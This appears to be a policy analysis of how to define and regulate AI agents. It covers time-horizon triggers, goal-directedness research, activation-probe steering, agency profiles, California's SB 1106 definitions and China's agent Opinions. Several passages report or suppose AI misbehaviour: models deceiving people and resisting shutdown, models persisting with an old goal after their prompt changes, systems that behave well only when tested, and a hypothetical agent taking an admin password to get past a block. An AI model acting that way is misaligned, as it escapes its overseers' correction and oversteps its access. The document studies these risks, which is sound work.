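Task length would work better as a trigger for duties on model developers, alongside training computation. A developer can measure a model's time horizon only once the model exists, but the horizon is closer than computation to what the regulator wants to know, and a duty to run further tests before release could wait for that measurement. The European Commission could also consider the horizon as evidence when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, because officials could take the uncertainty in the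 estimate into account. A fixed number of hours in a statute would soon be out of date, since horizons have been doubling within months.

Researchers can use the measure more freely because they often need only to compare models, not to know each model's exact value. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in individual horizons, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result together. ErnestScribbler likewise found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

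*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the measure cannot even separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is clearly the better model, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. The overlap is less damaging than it looks, because both models attempted the same tasks. A researcher can compare them task by task, which cancels out much of the uncertainty about how hard the tasks are. That uncertainty remains when a regulator has to decide whether a single model is above eight hours, because the decision doesn't involve comparing two models.

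## Measures of goal pursuit and multi-dimensional profiles

Tool access, autonomy level and task horizon describe what a system can reach, who checks it and how much work it can finish. They don't measure how persistently a system pursues a goal when something gets in its way, which many safety researchers care about more. Two programming agents could match on all three criteria, with the same shell, the same permission to act without approval and the same eight-hour horizon, but respond differently when they lack the password to a database they need. One might report the problem and stop, while the other might search the company's files for an administrator's password and log in with it.

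*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. But an inspector can't look up a system's goals in a configuration file, because the goal a developer wrote in the system prompt may differ from whatever the system's behaviour is organised around. A definition of "agent" based on goal pursuit therefore has to explain what it means for a system to have a goal and how to tell whether it has one.

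### From useful descriptions to a causal test

According to Dennett, a system has goals if ascribing goals to it helps people predict what it does. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance and contrasts it with the physical and design stances. From the physical stance, someone would predict a thermostat's behaviour from the metal strip inside it, which bends as the room cools. From the design stance, they would predict that it will switch the heater on below 20°C because it was designed to. From the intentional stance, they would say that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder. The intentional stance adds nothing for a thermostat, but it is useful for a chess program because the other two stances are hopelessly complicated to apply, while assuming that the program wants to win predicts its next move quite well.

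In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a method for estimating the probability that "agent" describes a system's behaviour better than "device" does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested it only in small grid worlds. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that such a method considers only what a system actually does. It could wrongly classify a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe as an agent that minimises the flow of water, even though the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

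Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. (A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does.) In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 70 percent if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 percent if it chooses left.

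Suppose researchers put the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that switches to the left is responding to the consequences of its choice. The researchers can also separate goals from means. A mouse that wants cheese cares about the ice only because where it ends up affects whether it eats. If the researchers make the cheese's arrival independent of the mouse's position, changes to the ice should no longer affect the mouse's choice.

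For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the system includes its designers. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches it on whenever the temperature falls below 20°C, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent on its own. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built it to switch the heater on above 20°C. The system that includes them would therefore adapt, which makes it an agent. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight rather than a defect, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Similarly, when a program learns by trial and error, they consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns.

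Once trained, a language model usually doesn't learn between tasks either, but it can respond to new information within one. An inspector could swap the effects of two tools in a simulation, tell the system about the swap, and see whether it changes its plan. Such experiments are easy to run in software, so the causal definition is more practical than it first looks. However, even a chatbot that changes search engines after learning that the first one returns nonsense would meet this definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts a version that also requires a system to represent how actions relate to outcomes, but this is harder to check from outside. The test does not measure how hard or how long a system pursues a goal, so it is better at telling agents from objects like rocks than at telling dangerous agents from harmless ones.

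### Agency and the frame of reference

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this into a general claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that somebody has to make a choice before applying each one:

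- Individuality: the system has a boundary. It could enclose the thermostat alone or the heater too.
- Source of action: the system causes its own actions, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Whether it does depends on which causes the observer includes.
- Normativity: the system has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can seem to have the goal of setting it to 20°C, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing trivial goals.
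- Adaptivity: inputs change what the system does. A working thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but it always follows the same rule, so it is adaptive only if a change of output is enough.

Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That would matter less to someone drafting a statute than to a biologist trying to discover which organisms are agents. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A statute could likewise set the boundary around the finished product, including its model, scaffold and tools but not the company's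 engineers. A drafter who knows the purpose of a rule has reasons to prefer one boundary to another, although Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary.

Fixing the boundary does not settle which goal to test for. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a mouse running towards cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on its guess about the other's, and the calculations quickly become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. A tester can avoid part of this problem by assigning the goal herself and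 measuring how the system pursues it, but she would then learn little about unassigned goals, which worry safety researchers most.

### The proposal to regulate agency directly

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit agency itself. They cite experiments in which language models deceived people and resisted shutdown, and they identify the system's agency as the source of such behaviour. Most tests of agents, they argue, measure how many tasks a system completes, and so confuse agency with intelligence. They propose three dimensions instead:

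- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, whatever the task at hand requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without continuous oversight, making reasonable assumptions where it could have asked.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first approach fails.

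Independent operation largely overlaps with autonomy level, while the other two dimensions are new. Boddy and Joseph chose these three dimensions because they appear most often in the literature, and do not claim that the three are sufficient.

They plan to read these dimensions from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to give a score. Developers would train probes on multi-step scenarios for each dimension. A "reader" probe would then report, for example, how much persistence the activations indicate, while a "control" probe would supply the direction in which to push them. Boddy and Joseph write the adjustment as

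h ← h + αv

where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, v is the direction and α is the size of the push. An operator would set a slider for each dimension between −1 and 1, and software would keep adjusting α until the reader's score matched the slider. Critical infrastructure might run with low rigidity, low independence and high persistence, since its operators want reliability. A research assistant could have more independence.

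Boddy and Joseph describe four kinds of regulation that such measurements would allow. Developers would test high-risk agents under adversarial conditions before release, to see whether they stay controllable and within their designated limits. Policymakers would set different limits for different fields, so that a very capable system could still operate in a sensitive field with little agency. Insurers would charge more for high-agency systems, which would reward safer designs. Finally, regulators would set hard ceilings on agency and ban further development or deployment of systems that exceed them, to prevent society-wide harm.

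Measuring agency with linear probes is still mostly a proposal. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that linear probes can identify and control a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that the same method will work for agency, but say that it needs validation. This is a large step, because a user's age stays the same throughout a conversation, while an aspect of agency such as persistence shows only over many actions and when something goes wrong. Researchers would also have to label scenarios as more or less persistent before training the probes, so the method still needs a behavioural definition of persistence.

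Boddy and Joseph expect internal measurements to resist deception better than tests of a model's output. That is plausible, but if the reader's score fell while the system went on evading restrictions, the slider would give false reassurance. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a small company renting a model over the internet doesn't have. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could run it without the sliders. The duty to measure would therefore have to fall mainly on model developers, and a ceiling would be hard to enforce after an open release.

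### Evidence from language models

Boddy and Joseph want to separate agency from intelligence, but a system needs some competence to change its strategy after a failure. Everitt and colleagues had already found a way to allow for this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full capability − random score)

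In one test, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill, tested separately, implies that it could reach 17 cm. If it reaches 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

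Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in roughly the same order on these tests, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But these models are now old, and the tests covered only goals stated in the prompt.

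Newer models keep to a stated goal much better than older ones, though not in all conditions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages from stakeholders and others pressed them to cut emissions. Drift was roughly the share of the budget invested in stocks that served the other goal. Over 30 steps, all the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Two that had resisted the direct pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the different versions of this experiment. A persistence score from a test where the agent starts fresh may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when it takes over another agent's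 unfinished work.

Persistence is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through to give the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. This may have been deliberate, or the models may have failed to detect the change. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, and that models' current inability to hold a goal for long limits their ability to deceive. Turning down a single slider for goal persistence might reduce both the persistence customers want for finishing difficult jobs and the kind that worries regulators, where a system continues after someone has told it to stop.

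The best evidence on reading goals from inside a model comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid, and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Small neural-network probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. On 11 × 11 grids they reached 76 percent, compared with 39 percent for linear probes. Another decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It predicted the next five moves correctly about 7 percent of the time, which is poor but far above the chance rate of 0.1 percent.

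On average, 58 percent of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the map that the probes reconstructed, so many of its errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. An inspector who only watched its behaviour could not have told these two causes apart.

Changing the model's behaviour proved harder. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This affected the model's moves only when done across all layers at once and at particular positions in the text. Boddy and Joseph's sliders depend on linear probes and on pushing activations at selected layers, so both results are discouraging for their plan. They don't refute it, because a map of a grid differs from a disposition such as persistence, and the experiments covered one small model. For now,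 the evidence supports using internal measurements for research more than for deciding whether a company has broken a limit.

### Profiles in place of a yes-or-no category

If agency has several dimensions that vary independently, "Is it an agent?" may be the wrong question for a law to ask. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They identify four features that increase it, particularly in combination:

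- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

A person who uses a search engine to compile a literature review types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text herself. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself, so it scores higher on underspecification and directness. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agentic, a distinction that would be lost if agency were defined by autonomy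 alone. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) attributes the new risks of agentic systems to the same four features.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide each of their four dimensions into numbered levels. Besides the autonomy and efficacy scales described earlier, they grade goal complexity from a single goal that a system pursues directly (GC.1), through goals that it breaks into many subgoals and has to balance (GC.4), to goals that it generates without limit (GC.5). They grade generality from one speciality (G.1) to all human cognitive tasks (G.5). Their examples include AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools.

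| Dimension | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses and plays its moves, but people start and end games | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
| Efficacy | E.1: affects only a simulated board | E.3: acts mainly through people, but can also operate a computer |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: pursues one goal through a complex series of moves | GC.4: coordinates several objectives |
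| Generality | G.1: plays only Go | G.3: works across several kinds of task |

The two systems have the same autonomy level, so a rule based on autonomy would treat them alike. AlphaGo chooses moves to maximise its chance of winning, so a rule based on goal-directedness might even rank it higher, although it can't harm anyone by winning at Go. This counts against making goal pursuit the sole test of agency, however central it is to safety.

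Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile also has a gap, because goal complexity measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, not how persistently the system pursues it. The two programming agents at the start of this section could both be at GC.4. Boddy and Joseph's persistence would distinguish them if someone could measure it reliably. *Defining AI Agents* collects existing measures for a profile with five dimensions, but many of these measures assess competence. For example, one index of tool use adds a point for the best use of a tool and subtracts half a point for ignoring a better one. An agent could therefore score well by picking the most effective tool for breaking into a database.

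### Where the cut-offs go

A duty, such as testing a product, either applies to a company or doesn't, so using a profile to decide requires a cutoff. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set cutoffs on an average of several scales. They score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions not requested in a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence. Average scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6 mark the boundaries between five levels, and systems at higher levels require more oversight.

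Their own example shows that a small judgment can change a system's level. A hypothetical system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, the boundary of level 3. If a rater took one point off one dimension, the average would fall to 2.8 and the system would drop to level 2. Averaging can also hide a dangerous combination. A system with scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0, where the zero is for foresight, would average 2.8 and get less oversight than one that scored 3 on everything, although it pursues its goals harder and anticipates none of the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari call the cut-offs provisional and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the scores. They also suggest adjusting oversight based on individual dimensions, which doesn't require an average, such as by restricting long tasks for a system with high commitment but little foresight.

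Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach a different kind of duty to each dimension. Autonomy would determine how a system is monitored, with periodic review at A.1 and possibly continuous monitoring and an override at A.4. Efficacy would determine safety measures and impact assessments. Goal complexity would determine how to check that the system does what people intended. For a simple summarising program, comparing a few of its summaries with human ones may be enough, but not for a system that trades off several objectives over a long plan. Generality would help decide whether rules for one sector suffice. Road safety rules can largely cover a Waymo driverless car, which is at G.2, but no single sector's rules would cover Claude.

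This reply multiplies the cut-offs, but each one becomes easier to defend. A drafter can more easily explain why continuous monitoring should begin at a certain level of autonomy than why "agency" should begin at an average of 3.0. A mistake on one scale also affects only one duty. The drawback is complexity. A small company would have to place its product on four scales, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reappraisal because new tools or memory can change a profile even when the underlying model stays the same.

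Some duties would still need to combine two dimensions. A monitoring duty that began at A.3 regardless of efficacy would cover AlphaGo. Requiring E.3 as well would exclude AlphaGo but still cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Waymo car (A.4 and E.4). An inspector could check most of this from permissions and settings, so the duty would still rest on a combination of the outward criteria.

Goal persistence is currently too hard to measure to decide whether a law applies, but the law could require developers to test for it. Once a system fell under the law because of its tools and autonomy, its developer would have to run tests that block the permitted route to a goal, then report how often the system stops, asks for help or looks for a way around the block. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned goals might behave well in a test when that serves those goals, so a high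 rate of evasion would be stronger evidence than a low one. A regulator could reasonably order restrictions after a bad result but keep the other duties in place after a good one.

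## Drafting the wording: the California bill and China's definition

Once a drafter has chosen the properties that matter, she has to join them in a sentence, and words like "and", "or" and "including" affect which systems that sentence covers. Within three weeks in the summer of 2026, for example, California's SB 1106 had two different definitions of "agentic artificial intelligence", and an advocacy group and a legislative committee each suggested another.

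### What the bill was for

SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people they don't deal with directly. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 1106* (2026), records that the Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 on 19 May, when the bill only shortened the deadlines for deleting such information from 45 days to 30. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, replaced that text with the definition on 11 June, after the bill had moved to the Assembly. The Senate's vote therefore doesn't show support for the definition, although a later Assembly analysis mentions a definition in "the Senate version".

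The bill placed no duties on companies. California's Office of Emergency Services already analyses the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, and the bill required it to cover agentic AI in its recommendations. The bill also required the Department of Technology, from July, to add agentic AI to its annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. A wide definition is safe for work like this. But Cabaldon also wanted to help legislators regulate agents later, and other statutes might reuse the definition and attach penalties to it.

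### The June text, clause by clause

To count as agentic under the June text, a system had to be "stochastic" AI. It also had to be capable, "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence", of all three of these:

- (A) working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking up or delegating tasks as it goes, which "may include" changing its behaviour because of outcomes and not because the user told it to or agreed;
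- (B) controlling or carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using external tools, making purchases, or entering accounts that require a login;
- (C) "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user, in other words getting outside them.

A final clause excluded any system that could respond only to direct prompts and instructions and had no network egress or shell access.

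"Stochastic" means involving chance. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can instead have the software always pick the most likely piece, which removes most of the randomness but leaves the agent's tools in place. An agent that could pay invoices before the change could still pay them afterwards, but its developer could argue that the definition no longer applied.

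In condition (A), the phrase stating that a system "may" change its behaviour in response to outcomes has no effect on coverage, because a system that never does so can still meet the condition. Condition (B) excludes almost no software, because a system needs to match only one item on the list and nearly all software controls or carries out tasks.

(C) is therefore the most restrictive of the three. Suppose a hospital runs an agent on a closed network, where it can alter every patient's record but can't reach anything outside. The agent could do a great deal of harm, yet (C) seems to exclude it. The reference to a shell might bring it within (C), but it's unclear what leaving a shell would mean, since a shell is a program that runs typed commands.

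The exclusion was almost redundant, because a system without network egress or shell access could hardly meet (C). It may have reassured companies that make simple chatbots. But courts generally try to give every clause some effect, so lawyers have a reason to look for another meaning in a redundant one.

The words "other agentic artificial intelligence" also made the definition circular. Suppose a planning program meets (A) and (B) but can't reach the network, while a browsing program can reach the network but can't plan. Together they have all three capabilities. If both count as agentic, each meets the definition by working with the other, but if neither counts, neither has an agentic partner and so neither meets it. Both answers are consistent, and the text gives no basis for choosing between them. Writing "other software" instead would have avoided the problem.

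### "All of" against "any of"

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, offered to support the bill if legislators changed the definition. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, quotes the center's three objections.

The Center objected to "stochastic" because the word reflects the design of current language models. It argued that companies already sell agents that work differently and are exploring designs that combine several approaches. It added that officials would have to establish how stochastic a system was before they could enforce anything. This last objection is convincing, because they would learn nothing from that work about what the system could damage.

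The Center also objected to the requirement that a system have all three capabilities. Its example was a system that carries out tasks autonomously and accesses external services but does not independently leave the network. This is a little awkward, since accessing an external service usually means sending data out of the network, and the hospital agent is a better example.

Finally, the Center considered network egress in (C) and the purchases and logins in (B) too narrow or likely to become outdated. It was right about (C), but the details in (B) could not exclude anything because they were alternatives to the very broad "actions or tasks".

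The Center's own text replaced "all of" with "any of". It covered AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents" for any one of three purposes:

- planning and carrying out tasks towards a defined goal with little or no human intervention;
- optimising towards objectives, in nearly the same words as (A);
- controlling or carrying out actions or tasks, running code, and using external tools, services and environments on behalf of a user.

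Adding a condition to an "all of" list can only shrink the category, while adding one to an "any of" list can only enlarge it. A drafter should therefore check the narrowest condition in an "all of" list and the broadest in an "any of" list. In the June text, "controlling or executing actions or tasks" was harmless because a system that met it still had to meet every other condition. The Center moved the same words into an "any of" list, where meeting them is enough, so the conditions about planning and optimising hardly matter. Limiting the item to work on behalf of a user doesn't help much, because most commercial software does such work.

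Only the opening words stop the Center's text from covering nearly all AI, and they cause two problems. The text doesn't define "AI agents", so a company would have to know what an agent is before it could tell whether its product was agentic. The text also requires several agents, so it excludes any single agent, however capable. The Center had criticized the June text for a similar flaw, saying it would exclude a capable system for lacking one feature.

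### Where the requirement for several agents comes from

A requirement for several agents fits one established use of "agentic AI". In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a study of how academic writers define "AI agent" and "agentic AI". The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, calls the terms closely related but "not interchangeable". AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. Agentic AI "generally refers" to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision.

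These are descriptions of usage, so they can use "generally" to allow for writers who use the term differently. Cabaldon, for example, described agentic AI systems as "also known as AI agents". But a statute has to specify whether it covers such exceptions.

The distinction is also a poor basis for most duties, because a single agent with access to a bank account can empty it without help. A law could reasonably apply only to groups if it addressed risks that coordination creates, such as agents passing mistakes to one another. The OECD suggests that policymakers could use categories based on a system's autonomy, adaptiveness, field of operation and scale of impact. It does not propose regulating by the number of agents.

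### The committee's case for simple and broad wording

The Assembly committee described the June definition as "neither simple nor broad" and argued that an umbrella definition should be both. It should be simple because companies, consumers and courts have to work out whether a law applies to a product without studying its technical design, and broad because later statutes will reuse it in very different fields. For example, California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect on 1 January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months.

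The committee also argued that legislators can narrow a broad definition more easily than they can widen a narrow one. A later statute could, for instance, define a "covered AI system" and place duties on those systems alone. This fits Schauer's point that exceptions are easier to accept than extensions. The approach works only if later drafters do narrow the definition. If they copy the broad one into a statute with penalties, the penalties will apply to every system that definition covers.

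The committee recommended describing "what a system does, rather than how it does it", so that the definition would last. Its suggested wording, based on the OECD's descriptions, would define agentic AI as any AI system "composed of one or more agents" that can split up tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and choose, direct or carry out actions in pursuit of "complex objectives". The system could do this "autonomously or semi-autonomously", and its actions could include using external tools, systems or services.

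"One or more" brings single agents back in, which clearly improves on the Center's text. But the committee didn't define "agents" either. The word is unnecessary if an agent is anything that can do the things on the list, and it adds an unstated condition if it means something more. Deleting "composed of one or more agents" would solve this.

The committee also departed from its own advice by including whether a system breaks a task into parts, which is a matter of how the system works. Software that made the same series of payments without first splitting up the task would fall outside the wording. "Complex objectives" and "semi-autonomously" are hard to apply because neither has a threshold, so a company might understand both terms and still not know whether its product was covered.

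### The July text

Instead of adopting the committee's suggestion, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved new wording from Cabaldon by 12 votes to 0, and it entered the bill on 2 July. The new wording defines agentic AI as an AI system that can work towards multistep or abstract goals, either by splitting them into tasks "independently" or by delegating them. The system adjusts its behaviour based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and it can "act in the world".

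The new text drops "stochastic" and the circular reference to other agentic AI, and it no longer requires leaving the network. It lists ways of acting in the world after "including", which normally introduces examples, so a system that acts in a way nobody thought of in 2026 could still qualify. The items in (B) formed a closed list.

The list of examples includes executing code, using tools, making purchases and accessing accounts, but the last example, "operating outside its own", is missing its noun. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), which reproduces the official text, has the same gap, as does the committee's analysis. Cabaldon may have meant "network" or "environment". The gap probably changes little, because the phrase is only an example and a system that can run code or make purchases qualifies anyway. If the phrase had been a required condition, it would have been unclear which systems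 met the definition.

The July text is broader than the June text in some ways but, less visibly, narrower on consent. Acting on outcomes without the user's consent went from something that (A) "may include" in June to part of the test in July. A system designed to wait for approval before every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. If the user can switch approvals off, the system probably qualifies, because the definition covers what it "can" do.

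The exclusion also has more effect than before, since it now removes a system that "only responds" to the user's direct prompts and instructions and also "lacks network egress or shell access". Many agents start work only when asked, then continue alone for an hour. If such an agent "only responds" to prompts, the exclusion could remove the hospital system that the rest of the new wording brought in. "Lacks network egress or shell access" is ambiguous too. It probably means that the system has neither, but a company whose product had web access and no shell could argue that lacking one was enough.

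| Text | Conditions a system must meet | List of actions | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June text | Stochastic, and capable of (A), (B) and (C) | Closed | Misses agents on closed networks |
| Center's text | Several coordinated agents, for any one of three purposes | Closed, but with a very broad item | Misses single agents and leaves "AI agents" undefined |
| Committee's wording | Made up of agents that can split up tasks, adapt and act | Examples | Leaves "agents" undefined |
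| July text | Splits up or delegates goals, adjusts without waiting for consent, and can act in the world | Examples | Unclear exclusion and an unfinished phrase |

### How the bill ended

The Assembly Appropriations Committee considered the cost next. The Office of Emergency Services wanted $350,000 a year for a contractor with expertise in agentic AI. In its analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the committee questioned whether a permanent contract was necessary, since the bill required no new report or risk analysis. On 5 August the committee put SB 1106 on its suspense file, a list of bills that exceed a cost threshold.

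Eight days later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided which bills on the list would advance. Its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists SB 1106 as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. According to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), a bulletin from an association of rural counties, bills that passed had to clear the full house by the end of August, so the decision effectively stopped SB 1106 for that session. Nobody had registered opposition, and the Center still wanted further changes to the definition. We can therefore infer little from the outcome about whether legislators objected to the wording or only to the expense.

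Another of Cabaldon's bills became law on 30 September, but it doesn't replace SB 1106. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the new law's text. The law provides that AI systems, "autonomous agents" and robots are not persons under California's laws on public records, open meetings and similar matters, so a program can't demand records in its own right. People may still use any of these technologies to take part in government business themselves, as long as the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The law defines "artificial intelligence" but not "autonomous agents". This causes little trouble because the law treats all three technologies alike, so no official has to decide whether a program is an agent or some other kind of AI.

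### China's definition by five capacities

China defined intelligent agents in its Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued these Opinions on 8 May 2026, together with the country's industry ministry and its main economic planning agency. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation with commentary, gives the definition as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

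The Chinese sentence joins the five capacities with a word for "and", so it most naturally requires all of them. "Autonomous" appears only once, before the list, which leaves some doubt about whether it applies to every capacity or only to perception. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, removes most of that doubt by translating the phrase as "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The original sets no minimum level of autonomy or length of memory, so a chatbot that searches the web and keeps a record of the conversation might arguably have all five capacities.

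Under item 11 of the Opinions, the duties that apply to an agent depend on where people use it and what effects it could have, which makes this vagueness less serious than it would be if heavy duties applied to every agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing (registration with the authorities), testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation, so a mistake about whether an office assistant is an agent would usually have minor consequences.

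Grading by sector can underestimate an agent with a dull job, since an office assistant may be able to read a director's email and pay the company's suppliers. Item 6 partly addresses this by classifying decisions instead of products. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- those that only the user may make;
- those the agent may make with the user's authorisation;
- those the agent may make by itself.

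The agent must stay within its authorisation, and the user keeps the right to know about decisions the agent makes on its own and the final say over them. The same assistant could sort emails freely, ask before paying an invoice and never sign a contract. Item 6 doesn't assign specific decisions to these groups, though. Geopolitechs lists some that regulators might have to consider, including placing orders, deleting files and approving loans. The user's final say is worth little after an irreversible action, so whoever assigns decisions to the groups would have to consider whether they can be undone.

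China's definition also has to serve a policy of promoting agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official linked the Opinions to a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for applications such as AI agents and new smart devices. A wide definition makes this target easier to reach. It may also attract companies that want official support, whereas companies have a reason to avoid a definition used only for restrictions. The official attributed risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. The definition includes autonomy but not permissions, so it would cover an agent with no sensitive access.

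### The legal force of the Chinese text

The Opinions are a policy document, which ranks below laws and regulations in China. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a state news agency report on the government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". Much of the text directs officials to research, explore or encourage something. Item 11 directs regulators to carry out filing, testing and recalls under existing laws and standards. A company is therefore unlikely to face a penalty just because its product has the five capacities.

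Existing law can still bind that company. *Lexicon* (2025), which Stanford University's DigiChina project wrote before the Opinions appeared, explains that Chinese rules on data, cybersecurity, recommendation algorithms and generative AI already applied to many agents, whatever their developers called them. The definition could also gain more force later. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation. If those standards or laws copied the five capacities without adding thresholds, companies would have much more reason to dispute what "autonomous" and "memory" mean.

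### Choosing the form of a definition

"All of" suits a definition that triggers expensive duties, provided that the harm requires every condition. A rule about unauthorised payments could reasonably require both access to money and the ability to pay without approval, since neither is enough alone. "Any of" suits an inventory or a warning system, where missing a system is worse than including one unnecessarily. A drafter could also require two conditions out of three. This would suit the Center's view that agents show the hallmarks of agency to varying degrees, but this rule would count every pair as equally important. Planning plus network access may be much less worrying than planning plus control of a bank account.

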